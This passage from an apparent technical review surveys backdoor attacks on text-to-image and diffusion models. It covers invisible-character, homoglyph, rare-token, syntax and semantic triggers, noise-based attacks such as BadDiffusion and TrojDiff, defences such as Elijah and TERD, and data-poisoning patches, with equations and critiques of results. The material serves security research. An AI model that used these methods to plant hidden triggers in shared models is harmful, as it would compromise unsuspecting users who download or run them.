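Whether a trigger needs to be inconspicuous depends on who enters it. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter types the trigger themselves, so it can look odd. An attacker who wants to spoil a stranger's picture has to get the trigger into the stranger's prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious version of an online prompt-improvement tool could do this by swapping a letter. The stranger would probably reread the prompt before using it, so the change has to be hard to see.

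### Characters that readers miss

BadT2I uses a zero-width space as its trigger because the character is invisible and has no meaning of its own. It measures its main success rates for patches, objects and styles with this character at the start of the prompt. The trigger is lost if a user retypes the prompt or software strips invisible characters. It can also enter a prompt by accident when someone copies text from a website that uses zero-width spaces to mark where long words may break.

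A look-alike letter, or homoglyph, survives that kind of cleaning. The Latin "o", the Cyrillic "о" and the Greek "ο" look the same on screen but have different character codes, so the tokeniser treats them differently. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek and colleagues replace every Latin "o" in the prompt with a look-alike for the target prompt attack, but only one for the attribute attack. The trigger requires a prompt with an "o", and they measured success only on such prompts.

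Look-alike letters are less neutral triggers than a zero-width space, because a single non-Latin character can bias the images a clean model generates. The attack grew out of this earlier finding. Swapping a letter also changes how the word is tokenized, so "dog" with a Cyrillic "о" no longer produces the usual token for a dog. People writing in English will almost never activate the trigger by accident, but Russian speakers type the Cyrillic letter constantly. Struppek and colleagues need only English text for training, so their loss does little to preserve the encoder's behavior on Russian prompts.

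Emojis and whole words have also been used as triggers. An emoji is visible, but few readers would find one suspicious in a casual prompt. It doesn't depend on a particular letter, and the attacker can vary its position during training so that it works anywhere in the prompt.

### Rare tokens and three backdoors in one model

A rare token is a word fragment in the tokeniser's vocabulary that people rarely use. Zhai and colleagues used three of them to put three backdoors into one model: "alz" for the landscape patch, "zshq" for the dog-to-cat swap and "sks" for the black and white style. The success rates were 98.1, 61.8 and 72.9 per cent respectively, close to those of the separate models, which used the zero-width space as their trigger.

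The slightly lower rates for objects and styles may come from fitting three backdoors into one network rather than from the triggers. Rare tokens evidently work about as well as an invisible character, and they are plentiful, which helps an attacker who wants many independent backdoors. Zhai and colleagues don't report how often one token produced another token's target, a kind of accidental activation that can happen only in a model with several backdoors.

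Ordinary prompts seldom contain "zshq", but personalisation methods such as DreamBooth also use rare tokens to name new subjects. A user who chose the attacker's token by chance would train a new subject onto the trigger. The greater drawback is that human readers and automatic filters can easily spot rare words such as "cf", which *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids for this reason. A model owner who plants a watermark can accept this, because the owner types the trigger and nobody else needs to see it.

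### "I love diffusion"

A phrase made of ordinary words is less conspicuous, but people often use parts of it in other prompts. Zhai and colleagues tested this with the phrase "I love diffusion", which the tokeniser splits into "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". When they trained the patch backdoor with the phrase at the start of the captions and took no special precautions, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the words.

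The design of CLIP's text encoder probably explains this. It processes text from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In a prompt that begins with "I love dogs", the vectors for "I" and "love" are therefore identical to those in the full trigger. During training, captions containing the trigger always came with a patch, and presumably few clean captions began with the same words. The network could therefore reduce its error by responding to any part of the phrase, and nothing in the training required it to respond only to the whole phrase.

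Zhai and colleagues fixed this by changing the captions in the regularisation loss, which trains the backdoored network to match its clean teacher. Half of the time they put some, but not all, of the trigger's words at the front of the caption, and the other half they inserted the complete phrase somewhere other than the front. For example, "a dog asleep on a sofa" might become "I love a dog asleep on a sofa" or "a dog asleep I love diffusion on a sofa". The clean teacher draws no patch for either caption, so the backdoored network learned not to draw one.

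After this training, the patch appeared only when the complete phrase was at the beginning of the prompt. That position is probably easy to learn because the encoder processes text from left to right. Only the standard start marker comes before the phrase, so the phrase's vectors are the same in every triggered prompt, whereas in the middle of a prompt they vary with the preceding words.

Zhai and colleagues offer only sample pictures as evidence for both the problem and the fix. They give no rate of accidental activation before or after the change, and they tried the phrase only with the patch. Because the trigger works only at the beginning of a prompt, a service that automatically puts its own words in front of every prompt would disable it.

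An attacker may also want users to activate the backdoor by accident. Jiang and colleagues show models in which the word "doctor" always leads to a white male doctor, "dog" to violent scenes and "electric car" to cars with a Tesla logo. Ordinary users supply these triggers themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything into the prompt. But such a backdoor is active so often that anyone who generates a few pictures of dogs will see that something is wrong. It suits a bias or an advertisement, which a user could mistake for the model's normal behavior, much better than it suits a patch in the corner. Jiang and colleagues illustrate these backdoors with pictures but report no success rates.

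### Sentence structure as the trigger

A trigger can be a sentence structure instead of a particular string. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the parts of speech. Its main template is determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. Many sentences with no content words in common fit this template, including "A cat on the roof stared at birds".

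They chose the template because it is rare in real prompts. They ran a grammar parser over DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users, and counted how often each sentence structure occurred. Most prompts for image generators are strings of nouns with few verbs, so a complete sentence like the template is unusual, although a reader wouldn't find it odd. GPT-4o then wrote 1,100 prompts that fit the template. They used 900 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing.

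Zhang and colleagues made the clean examples by swapping, adding or deleting words in the same sentences. This is another form of the remedy for "I love diffusion". Training on these near misses teaches the model to respond normally to prompts that resemble the trigger but don't match it, and keeps it from attaching the backdoor to the words themselves.

Zhang and colleagues plant the backdoor by training the text encoder to encode every sentence with this structure like one preset description, such as the Eiffel Tower lit up at midnight. They add another loss term that makes the cross-attention maps of triggered prompts resemble those of normal prompts, to evade detectors that look for unusual attention.

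The target appeared in 97.5 per cent of triggered pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over four backdoored models with 100 prompts each. FID rose from 19.08 to 20.82. Four templates of different lengths each succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time, but the longer ones damaged clean pictures more. Zhang and colleagues say most triggered prompts got past the detectors they tried.

Because the trigger is so exact, small edits to the prompt disable it. A user who adds a word may prevent the backdoor from activating without knowing it was there. This protects the attack from defences that alter the prompt and check whether the picture stays suspiciously constant, but it makes the attack less dependable in everyday use. The risk of accidental activation is harder to judge. The template is rare in DiffusionDB, but sentences of this kind are ordinary English, and someone who writes prompts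 as full sentences could use it by chance. Zhang and colleagues show examples of edited prompts that produce normal pictures, but they don't report how often the backdoor is activated by accident.

The attack also seems sensitive to its settings. It worked as described when 40 per cent of the training examples were triggered. At 50 per cent, the success rate was 98 per cent, but FID rose to 59.8, which means clean pictures were badly damaged. This sensitivity may help explain the much worse results in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, where the same attack succeeded in only 66.2 per cent of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and FID on clean prompts was 48.70, against 24.49 for the untouched model. Those researchers were promoting a rival attack and may not have tuned this one as carefully.

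### Meaning as the trigger

The rival attack, SemBD, is triggered by a combination of subject, action, object and scene, in any wording. The SemBD paper argues that word and syntax triggers are both patterns in the text, so a defender can list possible triggers and test them one by one. In its main example, the trigger is a cat in a yard chasing a butterfly. Both "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" and "This kitty in the yard went after a butterfly" activate the backdoor.

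Like EvilEdit, the attack changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. For each layer, it minimises

$$L_{\text{Bkd}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\alpha_k\lVert W_k^{*}c_{tr}^{(i)} - W_k c_{ta}\rVert^2 + \alpha_v\lVert W_v^{*}c_{tr}^{(i)} - W_v c_{ta}\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $W_k$ and $W_v$ are the clean matrices and $W_k^*$ and $W_v^*$ the edited ones. The vectors $c_{tr}^{(i)}$ encode the $m$ training paraphrases, $c_{ta}$ encodes the target prompt, and $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_v$ are weights. Each paraphrase should get the same keys and values that the clean model gives the target prompt. The attacker needs only 11 paraphrases and 800 training steps. With too few paraphrases, success was low or unstable.

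Other wordings work because their text vectors are similar, as with "dog" and "puppy" in BadT2I. If the encodings of two prompts, $c$ and $c'$, are close, their keys must be close too, since

$$\lVert W_k^{*}c - W_k^{*}c'\rVert \le \lVert W_k^{*}\rVert\,\lVert c-c'\rVert$$

and the same holds for the values. A paraphrase that the attacker never used therefore receives almost the same redirection as the training examples. But the inequality applies to any two prompts with similar encodings, whether or not they mean the same thing. The property that lets the trigger cover new wordings also makes it spill over to prompts about slightly different scenes.

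SemBD uses a regularisation loss to reduce how often incomplete prompts, fragments of the trigger prompts that lack part of their meaning, activate the backdoor. The loss penalises differences between the keys and values that the edited and clean matrices produce for these fragments. Without it, 77.78 per cent of incomplete prompts activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85 per cent on SDXL, a larger successor. With the recommended weight of 0.5, the rates fell to 3.04 and 5.72 per cent.

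These averages hide the harder cases. SemBD's developers also tested prompts that lacked a single element or changed one slightly.

| Prompt | Activation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (%) | Activation on SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No scene ("A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly") | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| No action | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| No subject | 7.0 | 37.8 |
| No object | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Similar scene ("A dog in the yard chased a butterfly") | 6.2 | 8.0 |
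| Two elements missing | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A person who wants a picture of a cat chasing a butterfly would thus get something else about one time in six on the older model and nearly one time in three on SDXL. Anyone who also mentions the yard will almost always activate the backdoor. SemBD has the least visible trigger of all, since no character, word or construction in the prompt is out of place, but to avoid accidental discovery, the attacker has to choose a scene that few people ask for.

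In the developers' own tests, all 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5 activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Over six random seeds, the activation rate averaged 99.95 per cent on that model and 99.82 per cent on SDXL. Five different pairs of trigger and target gave similar results.

SemBD's targets are scenes with several elements, such as an astronaut with a backpack riding a horse on Mars. This spreads the model's attention over more of the picture and helps the attack evade some detectors, which caught a single-object version much more easily. Part of SemBD's stealth therefore comes from its target rather than its semantic trigger.

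The success rates in these papers are a poor guide to which kind of trigger is most reliable. EvilEdit, which uses a phrase as its trigger, had a success rate of 75.75 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 100 per cent in the SemBD paper and 61.1 per cent in the BackdoorDM benchmark. Since results for the same attack vary this much between laboratories, a 20-point gap between two papers' triggers may have nothing to do with the triggers.

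### A backdoor in two halves

An attacker can also make activation depend on more than the prompt. People often assemble Stable Diffusion from parts by different publishers, such as a text encoder that handles anime vocabulary and a denoising network that imitates the style of the commercial generator Midjourney. Jiang and colleagues' attack, CBACT2I, puts half of a backdoor into each part, so a triggered prompt works only if the user combines the two.

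The backdoor's two halves, the text encoder and the denoising network, are connected through the text vectors. For a triggered prompt, the encoder is trained to return the normal encoding, except that every number in the first vector is 2. The denoising network learns to draw the target when it receives this vector. Each half also has a second loss that keeps it close to its clean original, weighted equally with the first by default.

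The attacker has to alter both the encoder and the denoising network. A backdoored denoising network should behave normally when connected to a clean encoder, which never produces the marker, and a clean denoising network has never learned what to draw when a backdoored encoder produces it. Altering the denoising network also allows exact targets, such as a preset picture.

This account doesn't seem to fit the paper's example, in which the Cyrillic letter is in the ninth word. In a left-to-right encoder like CLIP's, the first vector can't depend on a letter later in the prompt, so the published description may be a simplification. Jiang and colleagues add that other changes to the encoding also work.

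They tested two triggers, a Cyrillic "а" and the word "McDonald", and paired each with two targets, a preset cartoon and the style of Van Gogh. Their results table lists "McDonald" under "rare words", although they chose it as a common one. They evaluated the cartoon attacks with SSIM, a measure of similarity in brightness, contrast and structure that equals 1 for identical pictures. For the style attacks, they used a classifier to determine success.

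| Trigger | Cartoon, both halves (SSIM) | Cartoon, clean encoder (SSIM) | Style, both halves (%) | Style, clean encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "а" | 0.944 | 0.101 | 94.24 | 4.87 |
| "McDonald" | 0.948 | 0.120 | 93.85 | 8.61 |

This comparison of triggers is cleaner than any between papers because the attack and the tests stayed the same. The choice between a letter and a word made almost no difference to the attack's success. The few style pictures produced with a clean encoder may be leaks or classifier errors. The rate for a completely clean model would settle the question, but Jiang and colleagues don't give it. They say the backdoor also stays inactive when a backdoored encoder is paired with a clean denoising network, but their table covers only the opposite pairing.

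Jiang and colleagues also put up to ten backdoors into one model with only a slight loss of effectiveness. Splitting the backdoor into two parts makes each part harder to identify as malicious, because testing it alone shows nothing unusual, even with the right trigger. However, the attack only works if the victim downloads both parts, and most users who download one will never have a working backdoor. Jiang and colleagues accept this because they care more about controlling who is affected than about reaching many victims. They also suggest a harmless use, in which the preset picture is a secret message that only someone with both parts and the trigger can recover.

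### Which triggers have gone with which targets

The attacks covered so far use the following combinations. A preset scene is a fixed description that replaces the user's whole prompt, but the exact pixels can vary.

| Trigger | Patch | Fixed image | Object | Style | Preset scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Look-alike letter | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
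| Rare token or string | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ordinary word or phrase | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sentence structure | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Meaning | no | no | no | no | yes |

No results combine a patch with either of the two subtlest triggers, sentence structure and meaning. For sentence structure, this is probably because researchers have not tried it. An attacker could rewrite the captions of patched pictures to fit a template, use captions that almost fit it in the regularisation loss, and train the denoising network as BadT2I does. SemBD, which uses meaning as its trigger, is harder to adapt because it needs a target that a prompt can describe. To make meaning trigger a patch, an attacker would need to train on patched pictures, as in BadT2I, and caption them with many paraphrases of one scene.

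## Triggers made of pixels in the starting noise or input image

When a model takes no prompt, the attacker has to put the trigger in the starting noise, for example as a grey box. The target is usually a fixed image, because there is no requested content to preserve.

### How BadDiffusion turns marked noise into a preset picture

In ordinary training, the network only receives pictures mixed with plain noise. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, therefore gave poisoned examples a noising process of their own, which ends in marked noise. Their attack, BadDiffusion, uses

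$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0 + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x'_0$ is the target, for example a picture of a hat, and $r$ is a training picture with the trigger stamped on it. As $t$ grows, the target's weight falls and $r$'s weight rises. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the target and $r$ each have weight 0.5 and the noise has weight 0.866. At the last step, only $r$ and ordinary noise remain.

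Each round of this process adds $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$, so each step of generation has to remove the same amount. The sampler only subtracts the network's noise prediction, multiplied by a fixed factor, and the attacker doesn't want to change the sampler. The network therefore has to include some of $r$ in its prediction. For poisoned examples, it learns to predict

$$\epsilon + \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,r$$

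The fraction is close to $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ because $\alpha_t$ is always close to 1, so at high noise levels the network predicts the noise plus about half of $r$. Training on clean examples still uses the ordinary loss.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to fresh noise and runs the usual sampler. The attacker can leave out the rest of $r$, the training picture around the trigger, because that picture varied between examples and only the trigger could indicate that the output should be the hat.

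### Poisoning ratio and trigger size

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a small public model for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. The table gives their results with a 14-by-14-pixel grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target.

| Poisoning ratio | MSE to the target | SSIM to the target | FID on clean noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 0.241 | 0.00 | 14.83 |
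| 5% | 0.158 | 0.31 | 8.53 |
| 10% | 0.0070 | 0.97 | 8.81 |
| 20% | 0.000012 | 1.00 | 8.89 |
| 50% | 0.000015 | 1.00 | 10.25 |
| 90% | 0.0000098 | 1.00 | 19.09 |

They conclude that a ratio of 5 per cent is enough in most settings, but these figures suggest otherwise. Suppose each triggered picture is either a perfect hat or an unrelated picture with the original model's error of 0.241. An average error of 0.158 would mean the hat appears only about a third of the time, and the SSIM of 0.31 is consistent with that share. At 10 per cent, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 3 per cent. The backdoor therefore seems to become reliable between 5 and 10 per cent, and the average error mostly measures how often it fails, not how blurred the hat is.

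Lin and colleagues found a similar drop with a cat as the target. BadDiffusion's error was 0.02 at 10 per cent, 0.000026 at 30 per cent and 0.0000045 at 50 per cent. FID rose only from 18.21 to 19.27 over this range, but reached 26.54 at 90 per cent.

The damage that a high poisoning ratio does to clean pictures depends on the trigger. With 90 per cent poisoning and a small pattern in the corner as the target, Chou and colleagues measured an FID (lower is better) of 55.42 for the grey box and 7.98 for a stop sign. They suggest that training collapses more easily with a simple trigger. Most of their backdoored models have a better FID than the original, probably because of the extra training. Their control doesn't confirm this explanation, because they report an FID of 28.59 for a model fine-tuned on clean data and call it better than 14.83, although it is higher.

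The trigger's size also matters, at least for the grey box. In a test that apparently used 5 per cent poisoning, the error for the hat was 0.013 with a box of 18 by 18 pixels and 0.233 with a box of 4 by 4, which had almost no effect.

### TrojDiff's triggers and targets

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, developed a similar attack at about the same time. Its marked noise is a weighted mixture:

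$$x_T = \gamma\,\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

For a blended trigger, $\delta$ is a whole picture, such as one of Hello Kitty, and $\gamma$ is 0.6, so the picture makes up 40 per cent of the mixture. For a patch trigger, $\delta$ is white, and $\gamma$ is 0.1 inside a small square in the bottom right corner and 1 everywhere else, which leaves the rest of the noise unchanged. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, identifies the end point of the noising process as the key difference between BadDiffusion and TrojDiff. BadDiffusion's process ends in a marked training picture plus full-strength noise, while TrojDiff's ends in the weighted mixture above. The survey adds that BadDiffusion fades in the trigger using the model's noise schedule, while TrojDiff gives the trigger its own schedule.

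TrojDiff's network learns to predict $\epsilon$ alone, without any part of the trigger. The sampler has to remove the trigger instead, by estimating the finished picture as

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_\theta+(1-\gamma)\,\delta\big)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

An attacker therefore needs a modified sampler as well as marked noise. This rules out some attacks on other people's computers, but it lets the attacker adapt the backdoor to any sampler whose correction they can work out. Chen and colleagues did this for the standard sampler and DDIM.

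The experiments on CIFAR-10 tested three kinds of target: a category from the training data (horses), a category from outside it (handwritten eights), and one fixed image (a picture of Mickey Mouse). With the blended trigger and the standard sampler, a classifier recognised 90.1 per cent of the generated pictures as horses, compared with 90.0 per cent of real horse photographs. It recognised 99.3 per cent of the eights. The error for Mickey Mouse was 0.00001. The patch trigger did worse on horses, at 79.3 per cent, but about as well on the other targets.

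Targets that vary from picture to picture can therefore work about as well as a fixed image when the model takes no prompt. This supports the explanation that BadT2I's object swap worked less well because the trigger had to override the word "dog", not because pictures of cats vary. The comparison is loose, since TrojDiff replaces the whole picture and uses much smaller models.

Chen and colleagues noticed that FID on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher with the two category targets than with the fixed image, and suggested that learning a whole category takes more of the model's capacity. That explanation is doubtful, because on CelebA, a set of face photographs, FID was highest with the fixed image. The differences are all at most 0.25.

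The trigger also needs some randomness. A completely white patch, with $\gamma = 0$, raised the error for Mickey Mouse from 0.000015 to 0.0024, and in the test with handwritten digits an abnormal grey patch always appeared in the corner. Chen and colleagues explain that the model can't turn fixed pixels into varied outputs. A more direct reason is that when $\gamma = 0$, the sampler's formula multiplies the network's prediction by zero, so the network has no influence on those pixels. Their estimated value starts close to 0, which is mid-grey on a scale from −1 to 1, and stays there.

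Lin and colleagues measured a much larger error for TrojDiff's fixed image, 0.07, at every poisoning ratio from 10 to 90 per cent. If the error came from the attack sometimes failing, it should shrink with more poisoned data. Because it stays constant, it looks more like a difference in how the benchmark scales or compares the images, so it is weak evidence that TrojDiff reproduces the image inexactly.

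### Why the sampler matters

BadDiffusion depends on a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Chou and colleagues also tested it with DDIM, which usually adds none. With a stop sign as both trigger and target and a 10 per cent poisoning rate, the error was 0.0095 with the standard sampler and 0.128 with DDIM. The original model, which had no backdoor, had an error of 0.148, so the attack barely worked with DDIM. The rise from 0.02 to 0.36 in the benchmark probably also means that the attack failed almost completely.

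About six months later, the same three researchers explained the failure in *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) by comparing the equations behind the two kinds of sampler. At each step, a random sampler subtracts predicted noise and then adds fresh noise. A deterministic sampler moves only half as far along the network's prediction and adds no noise. If that prediction contains half of $r$, a deterministic sampler removes too little of the trigger. The network would have to predict about twice as much of it, $\epsilon+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,r$.

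VillanDiffusion generalises the attack with a loss whose correction is proportional to $2/(1+\zeta)$, where the attacker sets $\zeta$ to 1 for random samplers and 0 for deterministic ones. The loss also works with other noise schedules, including those of score-based models, which add noise without shrinking the picture. Chou and colleagues tested nine sampler configurations on CIFAR-10 and found that poisoning about 10 per cent of the training data was enough for the attack to work.

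The attacker still has to train the backdoor for the kind of sampler they expect the victim to use. Lin and colleagues report that VillanDiffusion reproduced its target notably less exactly with three faster samplers. They may have tested a model trained for random sampling, but this is a guess.

The text-triggered version of VillanDiffusion avoids the problem because its trigger is in the caption and the noise stays ordinary. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with low-rank adapters and a frozen text encoder, and tried ten triggers. The trigger "mignneko" worked well on both face and Pokémon captions. "Anonymous" worked on the face captions but poorly on the Pokémon ones, whose encodings it changed less. When a trigger barely changes the encoding, the network can't distinguish captions with the trigger from those without it, and draws the target about equally often for both.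 In the benchmark, this version had the lowest error of the fixed-image attacks, 0.001, but took over 29 hours to train.

The sampler also affects a simple defence, which Chou and colleagues found by accident in their BadDiffusion work. At every step, the sampler estimates the finished picture, and they clipped this estimate to the valid range from −1 to 1. With 20 per cent poisoning, clipping raised the error for the hat from 0.000012 to 0.109 and left FID unchanged. They left the detailed mechanism to later research, but it follows from the formulas above. For triggered noise, BadDiffusion's estimate is approximately

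$$x'_0 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{2a}\,r \qquad\text{where } a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

Early in generation, $a$ is small and the second term is very large. At $a = 0.1$ it is four times $r$. Clipping cuts off most of this excess, but the attack needs it to remove the trigger gradually. With the correction for deterministic samplers, the estimate is about $x'_0-(1-a)\,r$, which never goes far outside the valid range. This fits the later finding in *VillanDiffusion* that the backdoor still works with most deterministic samplers after clipping. Clipping also damaged clean pictures in that paper. However, *VillanDiffusion* describes clipping each noisy picture, not the estimate, so its test may differ from the earlier one.

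### Recovering the trigger from the model

A defender who has the model but not the trigger can try to reconstruct it, which is called trigger inversion. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), whose team includes BadDiffusion's three developers, searches for a pattern that keeps the noise shifted throughout generation. BadDiffusion's loss shows why such a pattern is detectable. Over many random draws, $\epsilon$ averages zero, so at the start of generation the backdoored network's average prediction for marked noise is about half the trigger. A clean network should treat the whole pattern as noise and predict roughly all of it. A program can therefore adjust a candidate pattern until the network's average prediction is about half that pattern, as long as it excludes the empty pattern, which would match trivially.

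Elijah then uses the recovered pattern to check whether the model has a backdoor and to fine-tune the model until the pattern no longer shifts its output. An and colleagues report nearly 100 per cent detection accuracy and say the method removed the backdoor completely in most cases. Lin and colleagues tested Elijah's removal step on four attacks, all with 10 per cent poisoning, including the invisible-trigger attack from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024).

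| Attack | MSE | FID | Hours to train | Change in MSE after Elijah | Change in FID after Elijah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.21 | 1.1 | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.50 | 1.1 | +0.13 | +1.53 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.71 | 23.1 | +0.04 | +11.65 |
| Invisible trigger | 0.095 | 58.19 | 9.1 | 0.00 | −39.26 |

Elijah brought BadDiffusion's error to about 0.36, the same value as with DDIM, so it probably removed the backdoor almost completely. It only weakened VillanDiffusion, had little effect on TrojDiff, and didn't change the error of the invisible trigger, so the claim that it completely removes backdoors in most cases doesn't hold in the benchmark. The benchmark has no figures for Elijah's detection accuracy.

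In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) recover the trigger in two stages. They first estimate it using ordinary noise as a substitute for what the defender can't know, then refine the estimate by running several steps of the sampler. One method can cover several attacks because these attacks share a mathematical form. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes VillanDiffusion and two other attacks with one formula, changing only three coefficients.

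TERD uses the recovered trigger to check starting noise before the model runs. It compares how probable the noise is under the clean and triggered distributions. If the trigger $g$ only shifts the noise, as in BadDiffusion, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

$$g\cdot x-\tfrac12\lVert g\rVert^2$$

A positive value means that the noise $x$ more likely contains the trigger than not. Lin and colleagues found that TERD correctly classified all clean and triggered inputs for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. To check a model instead of an input, Mo and colleagues use the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are.

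The perfect score is not very surprising, because this test is easy compared with recovering the trigger. The test's error rate depends only on $\lVert g\rVert$, the overall size of the shift. A grey box of 14 by 14 pixels covers 588 numbers across three colours. If it shifts each of them by 0.5, then $\lVert g\rVert$ is about 12, and the test makes fewer than one mistake in a billion.

### Triggers in a picture that needs repair

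A diffusion model can start from a picture that someone wants to repair or edit, as well as from noise. In inpainting, the model fills in missing or damaged parts of a picture. A trigger in that picture could make the model produce an image of the attacker's choice instead of the repair, and the person who uploads the picture might not know the trigger is there.

Chou and colleagues tested this with a BadDiffusion model whose trigger was a stop sign. They damaged CIFAR-10 pictures by adding noise, drawing lines through them or cutting out a box. The model repaired pictures that had no stop sign and produced the target image when the stop sign was present. The attack suits image repair because its poisoned training examples already combine the trigger with ordinary pictures. In *VillanDiffusion*, they tested the same three kinds of damage with several samplers and again reported that both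 the repairs and the backdoor worked well.

### Fainter triggers and their cost

A person may notice a stop sign pasted onto a photograph, and a program can search noise for an obvious box, so Li, Ma and Cheng use an optimiser to design the trigger. One part of their method adjusts a trigger generator, with a limit on how far the trigger may change any single number. A linked part trains the diffusion model to predict noise correctly on both clean and triggered examples. The trigger can depend on the input, so the model doesn't have to learn one conspicuous pattern.

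This attack had the highest error and the worst FID of the four attacks on starting noise in the benchmark. A faint trigger makes marked noise harder to distinguish from clean noise. Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in *TrojDiff*, where the success rate for horses fell to 83.4 per cent when they reduced the blended picture to 10 per cent of the mixture.

The probability test above also gives a limit on how reliably a constant trigger can work. If a faint pattern shifts all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-sized input by 0.05, $\lVert g\rVert$ is about 2.8, and even the best possible test based on the exact pattern misclassifies about 8 per cent of inputs. The backdoored network can't do better, because it receives the same input. At a shift of 0.1, the error rate falls to about 0.3 per cent, although the pattern is only a tenth as strong as the noise. A trigger can therefore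 be invisible to people and still work reliably, but anyone who recovers the pattern can detect it just as reliably.

The high FID probably came from the way the attack was trained rather than from the trigger's invisibility. After Elijah's fine-tuning, the model's FID fell from 58.19 to about 19, close to that of the other attacks, while the error of the backdoor's target stayed the same. An attacker might be able to repair the damage to clean pictures with the same kind of fine-tuning.

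*UIBDiffusion* (2024) uses a different kind of faint trigger, a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single pattern originally designed to make image classifiers mislabel almost any picture. The paper reports that one such pattern works with any image, diffusion model or sampler, with FID comparable to earlier attacks and higher success rates at low poisoning ratios. It also reports that the attack evades both Elijah and TERD. If so, the defenses probably fail to recover the pattern, since the probability test works well once the pattern is known. These are the developers' own results, and BackdoorDM doesn't include the attack.

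## Planting a pattern through the training data alone

An attacker who only contributes pictures and captions has to plant the backdoor through the trainer's ordinary loss. Attackers have this opportunity because many people fine-tune generators on datasets that strangers upload to sharing sites.

### A patch and a wrong caption

The classic method comes from BadNets, an attack on image classifiers that Gu and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker pastes a small patch onto some training pictures and changes their labels to one class, such as "deer". The classifier learns to connect the patch with that label, and later classifies any picture with the patch as a deer. According to *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), people can easily spot such a patch. Later attacks hid the patch better, but their pictures still didn't match the changed labels.

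In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried this method on diffusion models without changing the loss or the sampler. A generator reverses a classifier's input and output, taking in a class name and producing a picture. The patch becomes the target and the class name becomes the trigger, although Pan and colleagues still call the patch the trigger. The class name isn't secret, so anyone who asks for that kind of object activates the backdoor.

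Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two small collections, ImageNette (ten kinds of object) and Caltech15 (fifteen kinds, with 200 pictures each). Every caption had the form "A photo of a [class name]". For ImageNette, they chose the garbage truck as the target class. They added a patch to a share of the other pictures, such as churches and golf balls, and changed those pictures' captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the real garbage trucks unpatched. The patch was either a black and white square a tenth of the picture's size or a faint Hello Kitty image over the whole picture. They tried poisoning ratios from 1 to 20 per cent.

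### More patches than in the training data

Pan and colleagues generated 1,000 ImageNette pictures from the garbage truck prompt at 10 per cent poisoning and sorted them with trained classifiers. The table compares one set of results with the training pictures that had the same caption. The training figures are calculated as if all ten classes were the same size.

| Picture | Training pictures with the garbage truck caption (%) | Generated pictures (%) |
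|---|---|---|
| Something else, with the patch | 47 | 54.0 |
| Garbage truck, with the patch | 0 | 19.4 |
| Something else, without the patch | 0 | 0.5 |
| Garbage truck, without the patch | 53 | 26.1 |

The patch appeared in 73.4 per cent of the generated pictures. Pan and colleagues call this increase trigger amplification. Setting 73.4 per cent against the poisoning ratio of 10 per cent would exaggerate it, because all the patched pictures share one caption. The fairer comparison is with the patched share of the pictures that have that caption, which they calculate as

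$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt}+N_t}$$

Here $p$ is the poisoning ratio, $N_t$ the number of real pictures of the target class and $N_{nt}$ the number of all other pictures. With ten equal classes, $N_{nt}$ is $9N_t$, so a ratio of 0.1 gives 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent. The patch therefore appeared about one and a half times as often as in the relevant training data. On Caltech15, the share rose from 58 per cent, by the same calculation, to 94 per cent.

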